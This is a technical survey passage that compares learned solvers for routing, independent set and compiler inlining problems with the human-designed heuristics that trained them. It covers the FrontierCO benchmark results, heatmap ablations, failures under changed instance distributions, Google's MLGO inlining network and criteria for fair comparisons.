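Weak teachers can also help during pretraining. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of real text and the predictions of 24 teachers. One teacher had 0.7 billion parameters and had seen less text than the student. It improved the student's average score on 15 benchmarks by 1.3%, but made the student slightly worse at predicting text like its training data. This does not test whether a teacher's ability limits its student's, because the student also learned from real text and would have beaten that teacher without its help. The best teacher on those benchmarks was a well-trained model of the student's own size, which gave a 4.3% improvement. A stronger teacher, with 8 billion parameters and equally long training, gave 2.8%.

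Learned solvers usually start from random settings, so their labels are their only source of knowledge about good tours or schedules. The shares that Burns and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence of how far such a solver could surpass a heuristic. A closer counterpart to their experiments would be to train a network first on optimal tours of 50 cities and then on farthest-insertion tours of 500. If it surpassed farthest insertion, much of the improvement would be due to the earlier optimal tours.

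Weak labels are also less of a constraint in routing, where developers can measure the student's solutions directly. Burns and colleagues were interested in tasks where people may be unable to judge the student's answers.

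## Independent benchmarks and systems in use

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own solvers, usually on random instances like those used in training. They also chose the rival methods and the time limits. Other researchers have since run such comparisons under conditions they set themselves, and several of the reported advantages shrank or disappeared.

### FrontierCO

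*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes test instances for eight problems from competitions and public libraries. Five are the TSP, CVRP, MIS, the flexible job shop and facility location. The other three are the minimum dominating set (the fewest nodes such that every other node has a neighbour among them), the p-median problem (opening a fixed number of facilities close to their customers) and the Steiner tree problem (linking given points of a network with the lowest total edge weight). Each problem has an easy set, which the best human-designed solvers can nearly solve within an hour, and a hard set, which is still difficult for them.

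Every solver had one hour per instance on a single processor core, and the neural solvers also had a graphics card. The gap in this benchmark is the amount by which the solver's objective value exceeds the best known value, divided by the solver's value, so a tour twice as long as the best known has a gap of 50%. A solver that finds no valid solution gets 100%. The table gives average gaps on the hard sets, with programs written by language models in the last column.

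| Problem | Largest instance | Best human-designed solver | Best neural solver | Best AI-written program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 10 million cities | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| CVRP | 30,000 customers | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
| MIS | 4,000 nodes | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
| Dominating set | 4.3 million nodes | 0.63% | 100% | 5.71% |
| Facility location | 2,000 sites | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
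| p-median | 498,378 sites | 0.32% | 100% | 70.64% |
| Flexible job shop | 100 jobs | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| Steiner tree | 4,096 nodes | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |

No neural solver came first on any of these sets. Many of the largest gaps reflect outright failures. On the largest TSP instance, LEHD would have to run its network ten million times to build one tour, and the networks for dominating sets ran out of memory. For facility location, three branching networks all had the same 55.35% gap, which suggests that the solver never got far enough for the branching rule to matter. Gurobi, the commercial solver that came first there, had an advantage because the reference solutions came from its own two-hour runs.

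The easy sets are a better measure of the quality of the networks' solutions. LEHD's gap on TSP instances was 10.23%, although its developers had reported 0.72% on a standard set of random maps. On CVRP, LEHD had a gap of 1.97%, against 0.11% for HGS, the heuristic that labelled its training data, so LEHD failed the equal-time test on these instances. SIL, whose successor beat HGS on very large random instances, was well behind HGS on both CVRP sets. However, Feng and colleagues used a version of SIL trained on instances with 1,000 customers, and training on larger instances might have helped it.

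The choice of instances also favours the human-designed solvers. Their developers have used TSPLIB and the other libraries for decades, so they have been able to adapt their programs to these instances. FrontierCO therefore shows how the networks perform on unfamiliar instances, but it doesn't test the heuristics in the same way.

The AI-written programs came first twice. On the hard CVRP set, a FunSearch program had a gap of 6.52%, against 6.74% for HGS. On the easy MIS set, a Self-Refine program had a gap of 1.30%, against 1.51% for KaMIS, but it used the full hour while KaMIS typically took about four minutes. Both margins are small compared with the variation between instances. Self-Refine's program for the hard CVRP set had a much larger gap, 27.50%. Self-Refine used o4-mini, a 2025 model, and much stronger models now exist, so these results do not show what AI-written heuristics can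 achieve in late 2026.

### Heatmaps with the learning removed

Another way to check a reported win is to remove the network and see how much worse the solver gets. Two groups did this for heatmap solvers that rely on a long search. After the network has scored the legs, a hand-written program, which its developers call Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tour and repeatedly tries to replace a few of its legs. When it needs a new leg from city $i$, it favours cities $j$ with a high value of

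$$\frac{w_{ij}}{\bar{w}_i} + \alpha\left(\frac{\ln(1+m)}{1+m_{ij}}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ starts at 100 times the network's score and rises whenever adding that leg shortens the tour. The average weight of the legs at city $i$ is $\bar{w}_i$. The number $m_{ij}$ counts how often the search has tried the leg and $m$ counts all its attempts, so the second term favours legs it has rarely tried, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. Because the network supplies only the starting weights and the search then corrects them, the search might do well even if those weights are poor.

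Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replaced the network with a formula that depends only on distance:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d(i,k)/\tau}}.$$

They chose the single parameter $\tau$ by trying different values and measuring the tours the search produced. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, added two more substitutes. One is an empty heatmap, with which the search picks candidate legs by distance. The other scores each leg by how often optimal tours join a city to its neighbour of that rank (nearest, second nearest, and so on). Pan and colleagues also tuned the search separately for each heatmap, whereas Xia and colleagues' main comparison used the default settings.

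The table gives optimality gaps in per cent. Att-GCN and DIFUSCO learned from solved instances, and UTSP learned without labels.

| Source of the scores | 500 cities, default search | 500 cities, tuned search | 1,000 cities, tuned search | 10,000 cities, tuned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 2.36 |
| Att-GCN | 1.64 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 3.02 |
| UTSP | 3.41 | 0.90 | 1.53 | – |
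| Distance formula | 1.44 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 2.94 |
| Neighbour frequencies | – | 0.50 | 0.85 | 2.13 |
| Empty heatmap | – | 0.66 | 1.16 | 3.79 |

With a tuned search, the distance formula beat Att-GCN and UTSP at every size, and even the empty heatmap beat them at 500 cities. DIFUSCO's network helped at 500 and 1,000 cities, where removing it doubled the gap, but at 10,000 cities the neighbour frequencies beat DIFUSCO.

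Those frequencies still involve some learning, because Pan and colleagues counted them in tours from Concorde and LKH-3. They capture one fact about good tours, that more than 94% of the connections go to one of a city's five nearest neighbours. This fact may also account for most of what the larger networks contributed to this search.

Xia and colleagues also ran the equal-time test, giving LKH-3 the same processor and search time as the heatmap solvers, without counting the time to compute the heatmaps. The search guided by DIFUSCO had a gap about 42 times as large as LKH-3's at 500 cities, 13 times at 1,000 and 3 times at 10,000. LKH-3 had labelled DIFUSCO's training maps at these sizes. Xia and colleagues had to produce DIFUSCO's heatmaps themselves and warn that problems in its code may have inflated its gaps. With Pan and colleagues' lower figure for 500 cities, DIFUSCO's gap would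 still be about 27 times as large as LKH-3's.

Researchers had raised similar doubts about MIS earlier. Böther and colleagues examined a tree search guided by a network in 2022, and Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi reported in 2023 that modern graph networks did worse than classical greedy algorithms on problems such as MIS. According to *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, both studies concluded, much as the heatmap audits did, that the search matters more than the network.

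### Newer solvers

Learned solvers have improved since these audits. On the same 500-city test maps, Zhang and Swoboda report gaps of 0.25% in 1.0 seconds per map for COExpander, 0.21% in 2.5 seconds for Fast T2T and 0.11% in 2.1 seconds for their own TRM4CO. The tuned search with neighbour frequencies had a gap of 0.50% after 50 seconds. The networks ran on a graphics card and the search on an ordinary processor, but the time difference is so large that the new solvers clearly gain something from learning.

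They also need much less search, usually just a final 2-opt pass, which performs poorly without a network. On FrontierCO's easy TSP set, DIFUSCO with 2-opt had a gap of 4.19%, compared with 20.09% for 2-opt alone. On the easy facility location set, Gasse and colleagues' branching network cut the gap of the open-source solver SCIP from 6.50% to 3.22%. Both networks improved fairly weak methods, but the results were still far behind the best solver's gap, which was 0.03% on the TSP set and 0.00% on the facility location set. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether networks can improve strong heuristics in the same way.

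The newer solvers do not pass the best-solver test on the TSP either. TRM4CO would take about four and a half minutes to solve the 128 test maps with 500 cities, longer than the three minutes LKH-3 needed to match the optimal average length. At 10,000 cities, the best neural solvers not specific to the TSP produced tours 1.45% longer than LKH-3's.

For MIS on random graphs, samplers without learning are still among the best methods, but adding a network can improve their results slightly. Combining the sampler RLSA with COExpander raised its average set size from 45.05 to 45.27 nodes, the highest in Zhang and Swoboda's comparison, but increased the time per graph from 0.65 to 4.5 seconds. RLSA alone might have achieved some of that improvement if it had also run for 4.5 seconds. Another sampler, ReSCO, averaged 45.24 nodes without a network but took 73 seconds.

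All these TSP and MIS figures are for random instances like those used in training. FrontierCO did not test COExpander, Fast T2T or TRM4CO, so its findings apply only to the solvers of its time. According to Zhang and Swoboda, a more recent review, *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* by Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), also found that neural solvers performed worse than tuned heuristics on large instances.

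### Changed instance distributions

Most learned TSP solvers train on maps whose cities are scattered uniformly at random. Pan and colleagues tested such solvers on other kinds of maps without retraining the networks or retuning the search. On uniform maps with 500 cities, the gap with DIFUSCO's heatmap was half the gap with an empty one. On clustered maps of that size, DIFUSCO's heatmap was slightly worse than the empty one (0.88% against 0.79%). It was also slightly worse on maps where the cities were pushed away from a point or drawn in towards one. At 1,000 cities, however, it still beat the empty heatmap on all three of these kinds of maps.

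Li and Zhang (2025) offer an explanation for such failures in *Learning-Based TSP-Solvers Tend to Be Overly Greedy*. They found that on uniform maps with 50 cities, about 87% of cities are next to their nearest neighbour in the optimal tour. A network trained on such maps can do well by mostly going to the nearest city, and it cannot learn from that data when to stop.

They then built maps on which this habit fails. Suppose the cities lie along two parallel lines that are closer together than neighbouring cities on the same line. The nearest city is then always on the other line, but the best tour runs along one line and returns along the other. Circuit boards with rows of holes to drill have a similar layout. The table gives the greedy gaps in per cent for 50 cities. The third column is for maps that are dense in the middle and sparse at the edges, and the last two columns are for randomly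 disturbed versions of the parallel lines.

| Solver | Uniform | Dense centre | Parallel lines | Parallel lines, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP-Transformer | 0.2 | 3.0 | 29.8 | 0.6 |
| POMO | 0.4 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| CycleFormer | 0.6 | 13.0 | 70.2 | 2.0 |
| CycleFormer, large version | 0.2 | 9.6 | 93.4 | 0.6 |

The large version of CycleFormer did better than the small one on uniform maps but worse on parallel lines, so a network that scores better on the usual benchmark can also be more specialised. POMO, which learned from reward rather than labels, also did much worse on the new maps, so poor labels are not the only cause of the drop.

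Fine-tuning on disturbed parallel lines nearly solved the problem for those maps, but the benefit did not always carry over to others. On a fourth kind of map, which mixes uniform and normal distributions, fine-tuning cut TSP-Transformer's gap from 30.7% to 4.3%, while the large CycleFormer still had a 32.8% gap. Li and Zhang also prove that no program can efficiently generate every map on which few cities sit next to their nearest neighbour, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal. A developer therefore cannot cover all such maps in training.

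Some heuristics, such as nearest neighbour, have the same weakness and would also keep crossing between the two lines. But a student that beats a better heuristic, such as farthest insertion, on uniform maps may lose to it on maps like these. The experiments with heuristic teachers did not test this.

### A compiler that learned from its own heuristic

The clearest case in practical software of a learned solver surpassing the heuristic that labelled its training data comes from compilers, which translate source code into machine code. A compiler can replace a call to a function with a copy of the function's code, which is called inlining. Inlining can make the finished program smaller, because the compiler may then be able to simplify the copied code, or larger, because the same code now appears in several places. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, chooses which calls to inline using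 hand-written rules that engineers have tuned for years.

Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, trained a small network at Google to make these decisions for programs that need to be as small as possible. The training had two stages:

1. The network learned by imitation to make the same yes-or-no decisions as LLVM's rules, based on 11 numbers that describe the call and its surroundings.
2. The compiler used the network on real code and measured the size of the result. Reward-driven learning then made decisions more likely if they led to smaller code, with the size under LLVM's own rules as the baseline.

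The training software was an internal search application with more than 28,000 modules. The trained network made the application's machine code 4.95% smaller than LLVM's rules did at their strongest size-reduction setting. A larger network reached 5.94% with evolution strategies, a method that randomly changes the network's parameters and moves them in the direction that reduces code size. This required about 60 times as much computing. Trofin and colleagues describe the imitation stage only for the first network.

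This student passes the greedy test because the finished network decides once at each call, without any search. It also nearly passes the equal-time test, since it adds only about 1% to total compilation time. The networks also reduced code size on other software, including three more internal applications and a standard set of benchmark programs.

The paper gives no result for the network after imitation alone, so it does not show exactly how much each stage contributed. The first stage was meant to reproduce LLVM's decisions and speed up the second, which suggests that most of the gain came from training on measured size. As with learned branching rules, a bad decision cannot make the compiled program incorrect, because the compiler's ordinary code still carries out the inlining. In the version described in 2021, LLVM's own rules remained the default, and users had to switch the network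 on.

Marinov, Agarwal and Trofin (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization*, later improved on a reward-trained inlining network by returning to imitation. They compiled each program with several sets of decision rules, kept the decisions that gave the smallest compiled program, and trained a new network to copy them. This network then joined the teachers for the next round. After a few rounds, the newly trained network surpassed the reward-trained one they had started with. The method works like self-labelling, and it suits compilers because it needs few rounds of compilation, which is slow.

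A network may not be necessary, however. *Magellan* (2026) describes an AI system that writes the whole inlining heuristic as ordinary code. The system started from a rule that never inlines anything, and after a day and a half of search its code beat LLVM's human-written heuristic by 5.23% on an internal search application. The result is not directly comparable with those from 2021, because LLVM has changed since then. But it suggests that the gain may depend more on measuring code size than on using a network or a teacher's decisions.

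### What a fair comparison needs

The equal-time test should cover short time limits as well as long ones, because developers often present networks as fast alternatives to heuristics, and many heuristics can also stop early. On 11 TSPLIB instances with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, Feng and colleagues ran LKH-3 in a fast mode that took 0.2 to 5 seconds per instance, with gaps of 0.1% to 2.3%. The fast version of SIL took 27 to 42 seconds, with gaps of 0.8% to 11.3%. The student's time should include everything it does for an instance, such as computing a heatmap, and the comparison should state what hardware each solver used.

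The heuristic that labelled the training data also needs as much tuning as the learned solver. Pan and colleagues found that, with an empty heatmap, tuning the search cut the gap from 5.49% to 1.06% on 1,000-city maps. On 10,000-city maps, the gap with one learned heatmap ranged from 4.86% to 91.31% depending only on the search settings. Differences this large can easily exceed the advantage claimed for a new network.

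If a learned solver uses search, it should be compared with a version that runs the same search without learning. This control can use an empty heatmap or, for solvers like LEHD, a simple insertion rule. It should be tuned separately, because settings that suit a good heatmap may not suit an empty one.

Finally, the test should include instances that differ from the training data and that the solver's developers did not choose. A practical way to get them is to use newer data, as Trofin and colleagues did in the compiler study. Four months after the first tests, they tried the same networks on newer versions of the same software, compiled with a newer version of LLVM. The networks still produced smaller code than LLVM's rules, although the advantage had shrunk somewhat. A delivery company could likewise train a solver on one season's orders and test it against the old heuristic on the next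 season's.
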